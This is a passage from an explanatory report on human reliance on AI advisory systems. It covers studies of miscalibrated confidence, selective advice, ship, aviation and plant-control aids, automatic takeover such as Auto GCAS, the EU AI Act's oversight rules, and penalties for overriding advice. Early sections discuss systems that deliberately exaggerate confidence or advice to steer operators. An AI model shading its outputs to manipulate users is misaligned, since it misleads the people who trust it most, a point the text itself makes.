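Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback on whether individual answers were right, and assumed that people would respond the same way throughout. Real operators often see results. If the system displays 95% confidence when it is right 80% of the time, the operator will see about eight mistakes in 40 cases instead of the two that 95% confidence implies. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) assumes that noticing this mismatch changes people's trust, which then changes how much of the advice they adopt.

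Operators who notice the adjustment can cancel it. Suppose operators at 10 should move to 20 but go only halfway to the advised value, so the system doubles the distance and advises 30. Once they learn about the doubling, they read 30 as 20, go halfway and end at 15, where plain advice would have left them. The system would now have to advise 50 to get them to 20. A new colleague unaware of the doubling would end at 30 by going halfway, or at 50 by following the advice exactly.

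Softening advice is less likely than exaggerating it to lose operators' trust if they discover the practice. A worker who learns that the system recommends roomy boxes for awkward orders has little reason to distrust it, since the orders fit. The worker may even pack a suitable order into a smaller box. Operators can also keep trusting a tip after examining it, provided that its condition is accurate and they learn about important exceptions.

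### Whether adjusted advice is honest

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and do not propose it for practical use. In its defence, they suggest that the exaggerated figure may act as a nudge. People are poor at intuitive probability, so someone who sees 70% may not grasp how much weight to give it, and a higher figure could convey that better.

This defence works only if everyone misreads the figure in the same way. A person who understands probability will take the higher figure at face value and form a false belief. The same thing happens to the operators who go to 30 when the best value is 20. In both cases the adjustment harms the people who trusted the system most, and they cannot know that the designer adjusted the advice for somebody else.

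Whether softened advice is honest depends on what the display states. "Use box 5" is a fair recommendation if box 5 saves the worker time, but "Box 5 is the smallest that fits" would be false if a smaller one would also fit. A doctor who gets a softened dose recommendation should also be able to see the dose the system calculates to be best, because the doctor is responsible for the patient and may be willing to accept the larger change.

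The designer can often disclose the adjustment. If operators fall short because a valve sticks or a dial reads low, the display can show "set 22 to reach 20", and they have no reason to discount the explanation. Operators who fall short because they doubt the advice may discount a disclosed exaggeration just as they discounted the original figure. These operators need the reasons for the figure and a list of what the system has not considered, which is closer to what Balakrishnan and colleagues tested.

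The evidence supports trying better information first, but does not prove that it works as well as exaggeration. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured errors in demand forecasts, while Vodrahalli and colleagues measured answers to questions with two possible answers, so their gains are not comparable. A designer could test a display that reads "Best value 20. Operators who see this usually stop at 15." Operators who follow the advice exactly would still have the right number, and those who go only halfway would learn that they tend to stop short.

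## Choosing when to advise and how to display it

Operators may ignore even well-chosen advice if most of the messages they get are false. This is the normal situation for an aid that warns of rare events. If a hazard is present in one of every 1,000 cases, and the aid detects 99% of hazards but also gives an alert in 5% of safe cases, only about 2% of its alerts are real. In 100,000 cases there are 99 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones. In general, with a base rate p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

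share of alerts that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Better detection barely changes this share, because nearly all the cases are safe. The table uses invented numbers to compare several changes over 100,000 cases with 100 hazards. In the last row, the aid works only in fog, which accounts for 4,000 of the cases and 80 of the hazards.

| Design | Alerts | Hazards missed | Share of alerts that are real |
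|---|---|---|---|
| Original aid | 5,094 | 1 | 1.9% |
| Detects every hazard | 5,095 | 0 | 2.0% |
| False alarms in 1% of safe cases | 1,098 | 1 | 9% |
| Higher threshold: 80% detection, 0.5% false alarms | 580 | 20 | 14% |
| Original aid, switched on only in fog | 275 | 21 | 29% |

An aid limited to fog misses about as many hazards as one with a raised threshold, but it produces half as many alerts. A designer should therefore find out where hazards are concentrated before adjusting the threshold.

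Whether 20 more misses are acceptable depends on how much harm a miss does and how operators respond to misses and false alarms. In the experiments described earlier, misses seemed to reduce only reliance, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. The original aid's 99 correct alarms are useful only if operators still respond after dozens of false alarms in a row.

### Advising only where it is likely to help

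Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a system that withholds advice when the person is likely to do better alone. They asked 1,096 online participants to estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Each participant judged 50 defendants and entered their own estimate before any advice appeared. The advice was an algorithm's estimate, and a second model determined whether to show it based on the case and both estimates. The researchers had trained this second model on 6,250 estimates by earlier participants.

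The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

| When participants saw the advice | Score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Whenever it was closer to the actual outcome | 0.825 | 72% |

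The last row is an upper limit, since no real system knows the outcome in advance. Selective advice worked better than constant advice, although participants saw it in only 37% of cases. Participants who received selective advice also kept some of their own strengths. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its advice almost stopped doing so too, even though such predictions had been unusually accurate.

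The gain is less impressive against a simple benchmark. About 33% of the defendants in the data broke the terms, so a person who answered 30% every time would also have scored 0.78.

The model may also have learned to withhold advice in the wrong cases. Its training labels recorded whether the algorithm's estimate or the person's was closer to the outcome. Suppose a defendant's true risk of breaking the terms is 40%, the algorithm estimates 40% and the participant estimates 20%. The participant's estimate will be closer whenever the defendant keeps to the terms, which happens 60% of the time, so the model learns to withhold correct advice. This could explain why participants given selective advice rated as low-risk 51% of the defendants who went on to break the terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. They also wrongly rated fewer of the other defendants as high-risk, 23% compared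 with 38%. A safer training target is the expected improvement in the score. In this example, the advice would reduce the expected squared error from 0.28 to 0.24, so the system should show it.

Adoption of the advice more than doubled when it appeared at random instead of always, so better timing cannot explain the increase. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to constant advice. Among participants who saw advice at random, those who happened to see less of it tended to adopt it more, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The experiment does not isolate the cause, and participants may also have assumed that the advice appeared for a reason.

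The effect of silence also depends on the user. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised either every time or only sometimes. They told the second group that the AI would be selective, but it was silent at random. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI was sometimes silent, while others tended to accept less. The self-described experts apparently tired of comparing the advice with their own judgment, and their acceptance fell over time when the AI advised on every decision. The others may have felt that the AI had withdrawn help they needed.

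That experiment used only good advice, so it cannot show whether the same people would also have accepted more bad advice. *When not to help* (2025) similarly assumes that advice is always correct. In its model, giving advice can therefore never harm the decision at hand, and silence is worthwhile only if it makes people more receptive later.

*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes deciding when to withhold advice from each person based on whether they would accept it and what it costs them to consider it. Suppose advice would save €30 and takes €10 worth of time to consider. The system should give it to an operator who accepts such advice 60% of the time, since the expected saving of €18 exceeds €10, but not to one who accepts it 20% of the time, since the expected saving is only €6. A designer who applies this rule should still have the system advise the second operator occasionally so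 that it can update the 20% estimate.

Noti and Chen's system needs the person's own answer before it gives advice. A doctor or planner can provide one, but a driver usually can't, so an advisory system for drivers has to predict from the situation alone whether advice would help.

### More adherence or better-placed adherence

Changing when advice appears or how it is displayed can make operators follow all advice more often, or mainly the good advice. Both effects raise the average adherence rate, so that rate alone can't show which one occurred. Suppose the advice is right in 60 of 100 contested cases and wrong in the other 40, and that following good advice gains 1 while following bad advice loses 1.

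| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator follows 50% of all advice | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Operator follows 80% of all advice | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Operator follows 70% of good and 30% of bad advice | 42 | 12 | 30 |
| Operator follows 50%, but the system withholds 10 good and 30 bad pieces | 25 | 5 | 20 |

Suppose advice is right in 60 of 100 cases, and following it gains one point when it is right and loses one when it is wrong. An operator who follows 80% of both the right and the wrong advice gains 16 points. An operator who follows 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice gains 30 points, even though their overall adherence is only 54%. If the advice were right in only 40 cases, raising adherence to both kinds of advice from 50% to 80% would increase the loss from 10 points to 16. A designer should therefore measure adherence to right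 and wrong advice separately when testing a display.

### Explaining the aid to ship navigators

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, measured both in a simulated ship-collision task. An aid recommended a direction, and students then had to turn left or right to avoid another ship. The collision rules they had learned favoured turning right, to pass behind the other ship, but a left turn was sometimes better.

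In the first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the aid weighed safety, efficiency and the collision rules. Its advice was right in 28 of the 32 scenarios that needed a turn. Students followed 61% of correct advice to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment with an aid that did not account for the rules. The researchers conclude that the explanation helped because students understood that there was a reason for the aid's advice to depart from the rules.

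The evidence for this is weak. The aid's algorithm changed along with the instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the explanation's effect. The paper's introduction also gives a figure of 63% for left turns in the earlier experiment, which would mean no increase. The paper first reports that ships passed at safer distances than before, and later that they did not. Students in the new experiment followed 72% of the correct turn advice and 68% of the wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart.

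In the second experiment, half of the 56 students also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. Seeing it made no detectable difference to their adherence, their trust or the safety of their turns. Adherence to correct advice was 76% with the confidence figure and 75% without it. Adherence to wrong advice was higher with the figure (61% versus 51%), though this difference could easily be chance.

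The figures themselves may be part of the reason:

| Difficulty | Displayed confidence | Advice right | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The aid's accuracy varied by 41 percentage points, but the displayed confidence varied by only 15 and made perfect advice look doubtful. Students also seem to have noticed that the advice was worse on hard problems, since they followed less of it there whether or not they saw the confidence figure. The researchers had instead expected people to rely on the aid more when a problem was hard. A confidence figure might work better if it matched the aid's accuracy and gave operators information they could not get on their own.

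Asking operators whether they trust a display is a poor way to test it. In the first experiment, differences in students' trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how much advice they followed.

### Giving pilots information before a recommendation

*Beyond Recommendations* compared four versions of a decision aid for airline pilots, with eight pilots using each. The first marked possible problems at nearby airports in yellow or red throughout the flight, so it could help before pilots had anything to decide. The second recommended up to three airports once an emergency had begun. The third did both, and the fourth showed the same airport data without AI.

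Pilots decided no faster with recommendations than with the coloured marks. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the AI versions chose an airport 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those without AI. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both recommendations and marks were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this is weak evidence from small groups (p = 0.07). Many of the pilots with both had already picked an airport in case of an urgent problem, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots with recommendations alone had to check them during the emergency.

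Early information helps less if the situation changes before the pilot can use it. Handling the engine failure took several minutes. The aircraft moved in that time, and pilots had to look at the map again. When the destination airport closed and there was no hurry, none of the versions saved time.

The coloured marks could also mislead pilots. In the airport-closure scenario, the system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots without AI treated the wet runways as a minor matter, but many who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore. One gave this as the reason for considering Hanover, which was filling up with other diverted flights. A red mark against one airport works much like a recommendation for another, so the system should use red only for problems that would make a pilot change plans.

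In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the most useful feature was having so much information in one place. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the system had counted, such as whether the flight time included the approach. Only three or four asked how it weighted the criteria or why it had made a recommendation. This fits the earlier finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that people forecast better when they know which information an algorithm has used. It also suggests displaying a short list of what the advice includes and leaves out.

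### Pointing out a decision or naming the action

An attention signal flags a decision as important, while an action signal shows the operator what to do. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* summarises an experiment by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues that compared the two with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, the system showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only flagged those moments, and in the rest it gave no help.

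Action signals and attention signals both led to better play than no help. Action signals improved the flagged move more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Attention signals improved the later moves as well. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, while weaker players got less.

The researchers attribute the later mistakes to reduced effort, and one player admitted to becoming lazy. The mistakes may also occur because the best move can lead to a position that the player would not have chosen and does not know how to play. In the five-state example, good advice likewise leads the operator into a state they handle badly. If this is the cause, showing the next few moves might help more than urging the player to concentrate.

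An attention signal suits an expert who has time to think and will have to make the next decision alone. It would be useless 25 seconds before a mid-air collision, when the pilot needs to know whether to climb or descend. Adherence is also harder to define, because the signal does not recommend an action. The designer has to compare the quality of decisions with and without the signal.

### Guidance in a plant control room

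Plant operators usually have written procedures already, so AI guidance has to fit with those procedures. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, dealt with three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had paper procedures and an unsorted list of alarms. A second had the same procedures with alarms sorted by priority. A third had sorted alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had the same setup as the third plus AI guidance.

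Many people in the fourth group used the ordinary on-screen procedures and ignored the AI. Some turned to it only when they lacked time to read a full procedure. Others tried to follow both, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and gave up on the AI. Several did not notice its suggestions immediately. These are the researchers' observations, without counts, but they suggest that a second source of guidance can reduce adherence even if both sources are correct. A designer could avoid the conflict by having the AI highlight the relevant step in the existing procedure.

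Some operators deviated because procedures did not always say how long to wait after an action, so they were tempted to act again too soon. Others saw no sign that their action had worked and tried something else, which was sometimes wrong. A message such as "Valve open. Pressure should start to fall within two minutes" would address both problems. It would encourage adherence only when the advice is right, because the operator would see if the pressure failed to fall.

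The group with unsorted alarms took longer to respond and often had to guess which alarm mattered. If alarms are sorted by priority, a sensitive aid can sound only the few that are most likely to be real or most serious and list the others silently, instead of sounding thousands of equally loud alarms.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 people with and without AI guidance in the same kind of simulated plant. They report better performance and less workload with the AI. Their account of situational awareness (how well people understood what was happening in the plant) is less clear, because the abstract reports an improvement while the introduction warns of a possible loss and of over-reliance. A designer should therefore check whether operators can still explain the plant's state while following the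 guidance.

### Letting operators adjust the advice

People may also accept advice more readily if they can change it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

A tight limit on adjustments reduces the harm from bad judgment but also blocks good judgment. In the earlier forecasting example, the manager's own forecast was 20 too low for the ordinary product and exactly right for the promoted one. If the manager can change each of the system's forecasts by at most 5, the error falls from 20 to 5 for the ordinary product but rises from 0 to 35 for the promoted one. A tight limit looks like a poor choice for sales forecasts, because large adjustments tended to help and small ones often did harm in the field data from Fildes and colleagues. The company could instead allow any adjustment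 but ask for a reason when it is large.

Operators can also adjust a system until it supports the choice they already prefer. Some pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* edited the criteria to see whether their preferred airport would move up the list. Those who succeeded took the new ranking as confirmation, although they had removed or relaxed the criteria that counted against that airport. One pilot could not get this result and reconsidered. Showing the original ranking beside the adjusted one would make it harder to mistake the edited result for independent support.

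### Speed displays for drivers

The drivers in Hasan and colleagues' simulator study preferred advice that stayed the same for 10 seconds. Some were comfortable at 25 to 30 mph and others at 30 to 35 mph. Advice to drive more slowly made some feel that they were causing the jam, and one felt pressure from the long line of cars behind.

These preferences conflict with the system's purpose. Traffic on the ring road reaches its highest average speed at a steady 8.65 m/s, or about 19 mph. A display that adapted fully to drivers' preferences would recommend speeds the traffic cannot sustain. Explaining why the speed is low, for instance with "Steady 19 mph avoids stopping", seems a better first step, although the study did not test it.

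The display marked the exact advice with a red line inside the green band. Researchers asked drivers to keep their speed within the band, and the speed reading turned green when they did. Hasan and colleagues recommend showing such a range where drivers can see it without looking away from the road.

A range is easier to follow than an exact value, but it lets drivers stay at one end. A driver who stays at the bottom of the green range drives at 7.65 m/s, and on a single-lane ring this slows all forty cars by 12%. If most drivers stay near the bottom, the designer can raise the whole range slightly, as long as the top speed is still safe.

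A simpler display could show only "faster" or "slower" until the car is within the range. This would correct a driver with a steady offset, because the word stays on until the car reaches the right speed. However, it can make a late driver swing back and forth. Suppose the driver speeds up and slows down at 1 m/s² and takes 3 seconds to react when the word disappears. "Faster" goes off at 7.65 m/s, but the car reaches 10.65 m/s, above the range. The display then shows "slower" until the car is down to 9.65 m/s, and the driver slows to 6.65 m/s before reacting. The car keeps swinging between 6.65 and 10.65 m/s.

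To prevent this, the range must be wider than the driver's acceleration multiplied by the delay, which here means more than 3 m/s instead of 2. A display that shows the target speed as a number avoids the problem more easily, because the driver can ease off before reaching it.

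## Acting when advice has been refused, and settling who decides

Operators will refuse some advice however well a designer times and displays it. The system's response can then range from staying silent to taking control. The right response depends on how much time is left, how much harm a mistake could do and whether the operator may have information the system lacks.

### A reactor that keeps getting hotter

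A hypothetical chemical reactor must stay below 200°C. It is at 176°C and heating up by 0.8°C a minute when the system advises the operator to cut the feed of raw material by 10%. Each 1% cut slows the rise by 0.1°C a minute, but only after a five-minute delay. The full cut would make the temperature fall by 0.2°C a minute. The operator cuts the feed by 3%. Five minutes later, the reactor is at 180°C and still heating up by 0.5°C a minute, so it will reach the limit in another 40 minutes.

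The table counts from that moment and assumes that the operator does nothing more.

| Minute | Temperature | Response | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180°C | Recompute the advice | Always |
| 0 to 5 | 180–182.5°C | Stay silent | Waiting costs little |
| 5 | 182.5°C | Ask for a reason | The operator has time to answer, and the answer could change the advice |
| 10 | 185°C | Repeat the advice with new information | The operator may not know what has changed |
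| 20 | 190°C | Alert the shift supervisor | The supervisor has the time and the means to act |
| 30 | 195°C | Cut the feed automatically | Serious harm is close, and no person is likely to prevent it in time |

The later times come from working backwards. An automatic cut needs five minutes to take effect, and the temperature rises another 2.5°C in that time. With a further 2.5°C allowed for errors, the system has to act by the time the temperature reaches 195°C. The supervisor may need ten minutes to investigate before then, so the alert has to go out at minute 20.

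The recomputed advice starts from the feed the operator actually set, which is 97% of the original. If the display repeats "cut feed by 10%", an operator who now obeys will end at 87.3%. "Reduce feed to 90% of the original" avoids the confusion. A system that recorded the advised cut as done would also predict a fall in temperature, and could misdiagnose the continuing rise as a cooling fault.

Staying silent for five minutes does little harm here. If the operator makes the rest of the cut at minute 5 instead of minute 0, the temperature peaks at 185°C instead of 182.5°C. The operator may be cutting the feed in stages, in which case a message would only interrupt. Silence would also be reasonable if the operator had cut the feed by 8%, because that would have held the reactor at 180°C.

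Asking for a reason is useful if the answer can change what happens next. Suppose the operator replies that a second cooling pump will start at minute 15 and slow the rise by 0.6°C a minute. The temperature should then peak at 187.5°C, so the larger cut is unnecessary. The system can also check whether this happens. If the reactor is still heating up at minute 20, the pump has not had the expected effect, and ten minutes remain before an automatic cut. If the operator replies instead that equipment downstream cannot run on less than 95% of the normal feed, the system should look for a different action, such as increasing the flow of cooling water. When there are only seconds to act, the system has to ask afterwards.

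Repeating the same message gives the operator no new information. Suppose that at minute 10 the rise speeds up to 1°C a minute. Reducing the feed to 90% would no longer stop it, so the system should advise 85% and show the new rate of heating as the reason. It also has to redo the schedule, because the temperature would now rise by 5°C before an automatic cut took effect. The system would have to start the cut by 192.5°C, which is only seven and a half minutes away, so it should alert the supervisor immediately. A rule such as "alert the supervisor after three refusals" would not account for how little time is left.

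A second person helps only if they can judge the situation and act on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make both understanding and control conditions for intervening. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The supervisor should also see the temperature trend and the operator's reason before the system's recommendation, because people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*).

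Taking control is hardest to justify when the operator has refused deliberately. An operator who has not reacted may be absent or overwhelmed, but one who has explained about the pump has made a decision, and the plant needs a rule, agreed beforehand, for when the system may overrule that decision. The automatic cut should not replace the plant's independent emergency shutdown, which has to work even if the advisory system is wrong.

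### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from fighter pilots who are about to hit the ground. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the US Air Force's *Airman* magazine, describes a student who lost consciousness during a turn at more than 8g. His F-16 dropped from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. The instructor saw the danger and repeatedly radioed the student to recover, but he was in another aircraft and could not take control. With less than four seconds left, Auto GCAS rolled the F-16 upright and pulled it into a climb.

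The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level, starts a 5g climb and then returns control. Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the pilot can override the manoeuvre.

Shapiro lists three requirements in order of priority:

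1. Do no harm, for instance by exceeding the limits of the aircraft or pilot.
2. Do not interfere with normal flying, including low-level missions and close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because a system that put it first would pull up whenever a crash was possible, which would make low flying very difficult. Auto GCAS waits until the last instant. By then, a conscious pilot who knew about the danger and meant to recover would normally have started to do so. Waiting therefore makes an unwanted takeover less likely, but it also leaves little room for a second attempt if the terrain data are wrong or the manoeuvre falls short.

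The programme stalled in the 1990s, partly because of how its reviewers had interpreted the accident data. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that their analysis left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated. Better warnings would do little to help an unconscious pilot, so this finding supported automatic action in particular.

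In testing that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.18% (the upper 95% limit), and real emergencies may be harder than tests. The Air Force expected the system to save ten lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s. By the time of a save in July 2020, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had counted 11 pilots and ten aircraft saved, and an undated Lockheed Martin page lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying into terrain. That is a developer's estimate, and the count of saves does not show how often the system has pulled up unnecessarily.

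The F-35 has had an automatic recovery system, Auto GCAS, since 2019, and the US Navy is now moving from warnings to automatic recovery on other aircraft. Its Super Hornets already have a terrain warning system. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), the Navy said in a budget request that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over the past two decades. In *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025), the Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, reports successful tests of automatic recovery on older Hornets. Installation on Super Hornets and Growlers will follow, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

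Garmin's Autoland does something similar for light aircraft, but keeps control until the aircraft has landed. It starts when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or someone activates it by hand. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes its first real use, near Denver in December 2025, after a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure. The two pilots put on oxygen masks and, according to the aircraft's owner, were ready to fly manually if the system malfunctioned. They apparently let it continue although they could have taken over. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still counts only one real-world activation, which is far too few to estimate the system's reliability.

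### Google's data-centre cooling

Google moved from advice to automatic control for a different reason: operators found that carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres, and staff checked the recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), the companies' own account, reports the operators' objection and says they also learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment.

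The 2018 system sends its settings directly to the cooling plant. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use, and chooses the most efficient ones that meet the safety limits. A person would find it tedious to do this 288 times a day. The local control system checks each action against the operators' limits before carrying it out. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary rules.

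Google and DeepMind reported that energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. The system also had more data to learn from over that period, so the increase does not show how much direct control alone contributed. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports later trials that saved about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites.

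Cooling suits continuous automatic control because each adjustment is small and operators can usually reverse a bad one before it does harm. Auto GCAS has to act in an emergency, but it controls the plane for only seconds, and the pilot flies the rest of the time. Unlike brief control, continuous control leaves operators less prepared to step in as the system does more. Mitchell and colleagues recall that Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. An exit button is therefore less useful if nobody has run the plant by hand for a year, so operators should practise running it manually.

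### Learning from overrides

A refusal can also improve later advice if the plant records enough about it. For the reactor, the record should include the temperature and feed, the advice, what the operator did, the reason and what happened afterwards. A short list of reasons with space for a note is quicker to fill in than a blank form. The list could include "system lacks information", "cannot be done", "other priority" and "disagree". Operators may still pick whichever reason is easiest to select, so the analyst should check the reasons against other records, such as the log of when pumps started.

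The same check helps to separate missing information from habit. In this invented record, both operators often cut the feed by less than advised.

| Operator | Cut too little when a second pump was about to start | Cut too little at other times |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 warnings | 3 of 20 warnings |
| B | 17 of 20 warnings | 16 of 20 warnings |

Operator A seems to be using the pump schedule, while operator B makes small cuts whatever is happening. If the designer gives the system the schedule, its advice will allow for the pump, so most of A's overrides should disappear and most of B's should remain. If A's remain too, the pump was probably not the reason for them.

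Retraining the system simply to match what operators do would be a mistake. Suppose an operator always makes 30% of the advised cut to a reactor's feed. When the system advises a 10% cut, the operator makes a 3% cut. A system trained to copy this will advise 3% next time, and the operator will cut by 0.9%. After another round of training, the system will advise 0.9%, although the reactor still needs a 10% cut.

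Agreement can mislead the system in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one AI action after another stop paying close attention. They warn of a feedback loop if developers then train on the results of this weak oversight. An acceptance that took half a second is poor evidence that the advice was right, so the record should also include how long the operator took and whether they opened the relevant data.

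Another mistake is to train only on cases where the outcome of inaction was observed. Suppose the reactor system gives 100 warnings. Operators cut the feed after 80 of them and ignore the other 20 because they know a pump is about to start. The reactor overheats in none of those 20 cases. It would have overheated in 20 of the other 80 without the cut, but nobody sees this because the cut prevented it. A model that learns the risk of inaction only from the ignored warnings will estimate it at zero, when the true risk across all 100 is 20%.

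Engineers at a plant have an advantage over a court here, because they can often use the reactor's physics to estimate what the temperature would have done without the cut. They can also run a small experiment on mild warnings, which leave plenty of time to correct a mistake. The system could delay its advice by ten minutes in one in ten of these cases, chosen at random. In training, each delayed case would then count ten times, to represent the similar cases in which the system advised at once.

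Somebody has to be responsible for making these changes. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, where developers look for patterns across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. If nobody is assigned to read the refusals, an operator can repeatedly refuse the same bad advice without any effect on the software.

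### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can decide not to use it in a particular situation, can disregard, override or reverse its output, and can interrupt it and bring it to a safe stop. The Act qualifies these duties with "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

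These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and parts of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

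Many advisory systems fall outside Article 14. The Act excludes purely military systems, such as Auto GCAS, and leaves civil aviation mostly to aviation law. An advisory system in a chemical plant is not automatically high-risk either. But the Act lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, which could include software that marks down a driver for leaving a recommended route.

Article 14 gives people the power to override, but it does not require their overrides to be right, and it does not cover what an employer may do to them afterwards.

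### When deviating costs the operator

When an employer treats advice as an order, workers can be penalised for departing from bad advice. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) recounts a 2019 employee chat post by an Amazon driver whose recommended route had no way in and no way out. The driver could ignore the route and get an automatic citation on his file, or follow it and never deliver the package. Over the next week, other drivers reported nearly a hundred similar problems. Enriquez, a sociologist who has studied delivery work, argues that employees should be able to override such systems without a penalty. A chat thread can't establish how often Amazon penalised drivers for leaving a bad route, but that choice would discourage anyone from correcting the system.

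Managers may also punish good overrides even without an automatic rule. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam. Decision-makers chose whether to follow an AI recommendation or use their own judgment, and managers then set their bonuses. Depending on the version of the experiment, managers saw all, one or none of the recommendations. According to the researchers' press release on ResponseSource, managers paid less to people who deviated from the AI, even when human knowledge had led to a better decision and outcome.

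The press release doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the pay cuts, so the strength of the effect is hard to judge. It also describes the results as evidence of over-reliance in many organisations, which is a lot to conclude from one laboratory experiment. Gaskell, in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, adds that managers were especially likely to penalise an override if the result was bad.

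That pattern is enough to discourage good overrides. Suppose an operator earns a €100 bonus for a good result. Following the advice works 60% of the time, and the operator's own plan would work 75% of the time. Without a penalty, the expected bonus is €60 for following the advice and €75 for overriding it. If the manager takes away €80 after each failed override, the expected value of overriding falls to 75 − 0.25 × 80 = €55. The operator will then follow the advice, although overriding it would be better for the company. One in four of these good overrides will fail through bad luck, so the penalty punishes some good decisions, even though the manager may think it is fair because it applies only to failures.

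Even if no manager cuts their pay, operators may follow bad advice to avoid blame, like a judge who hesitates to release a defendant whom the software rates as high risk. Concern for reputation can also discourage operators from following advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) points out that a worker who always follows the AI may seem to be making little effort, while one who rarely does may seem unwilling to adapt to new technology.

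Penalties also make the records less reliable. Operators who expect punishment will follow more bad advice, so adherence will rise and the designer may conclude that the advice has improved. Enriquez interviewed 50 middle managers, some of whom pretended that an AI tool had written their error-free drafts when it had failed to produce a usable one. A company that relied on those reports would invest more in a tool that did not work.

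### Who should have the last word

Kremer and colleagues want organisations to encourage employees to deviate from the AI's advice when their own judgment disagrees with it. This goes too far where operators' judgment is worse than the system's. Most of the bail judges in the study described earlier did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the car-parts merchants' overrides lowered profitability overall. Giving every operator a free choice would allow these worse results to continue.

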